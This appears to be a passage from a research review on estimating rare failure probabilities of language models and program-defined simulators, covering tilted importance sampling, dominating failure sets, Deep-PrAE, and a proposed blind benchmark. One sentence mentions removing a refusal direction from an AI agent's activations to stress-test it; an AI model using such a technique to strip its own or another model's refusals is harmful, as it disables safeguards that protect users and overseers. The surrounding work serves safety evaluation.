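Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, guard against missing failures partly by combining proposals tilted by different amounts. Each proposal exponentially tilts the distribution of whole texts by a score such as reading difficulty. To sample from it, a Markov chain repeatedly cuts the text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. The importance weights use the mixture of all the tilted distributions, so the weaker tilts still cover texts that are rare under the stronger ones. The method can still miss failures if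 the chain gets stuck or the score gives no indication of them.

A separate search for failures could supply the missing regions, but the failure that is easiest to find may contribute little to the probability. Cohen (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork*, shows this for sequences of k symbols drawn independently from a distribution f. Let Q be the proportions in which the symbols occur. There are roughly e^(kH(Q)) sequences with these proportions, and each has a probability of about e^(−k[H(Q)+D(Q‖f)]), where H is the entropy and D is the relative entropy. Their total probability is therefore about e^(−kD(Q‖f)). The most probable single failure has the smallest H + D, but estimation should focus on the failures with the smallest D, because together they contribute most of the probability.

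For example, a system might have one failing run with probability 10⁻⁸ and a million others with probability 10⁻¹¹ each. A search for the most probable failure finds the first run, which accounts for only 0.1% of the total failure probability.

### Applying the results to program-defined models

A sampler can learn only a limited amount from pass-or-fail results, even when the world model is defined by a program. But the program's text can provide the missing information. For example, a solver can use it to prove that no failure is possible on a branch.

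Deep-PrAE could suit some of these programs. In a power-grid model, higher demand and longer repairs should only make a blackout more likely, and a programmer may be able to prove this from the code, much as Barbot and colleagues used coupling to prove their inequalities. Random runs cannot prove the assumption, but they can refute it if a milder run fails where a harsher one is safe. The rectangles require only an ordering, so they also work for yes-or-no choices. The search for dominating points requires a fixed list of light-tailed inputs, so the programmer would have to draw a repair time for every power line, even those that do not fail.

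The easiest idea to reuse from the work on language models is to sample only the early choices from a changed distribution and the rest from the nominal one. This limits the importance weights in any program, but it helps only if the early choices largely determine whether the run fails. Removing a refusal direction makes sense only if the simulated world contains an AI agent whose activations the tester can change. The weight of a run would then have to account for the agent's random choices as well as the environment's.

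None of these experiments uses a program with random control flow and failure regions hidden from the people who tune the sampler. One team could write such programs, small enough for a model checker to solve exactly, with total failure probabilities near 10⁻⁷ divided among several unrelated causes. Some of these causes should be ones that the score does not help to find. A second team would receive the programs and a fixed budget that includes all training and search, and would submit an estimate and a 95% interval for each program's failure probability. With 200 programs, the share of intervals that contain the true value would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points if the intervals were valid. The first team could then add a new cause of failure to each program and measure how much the reused samples underestimate the new failure probability.
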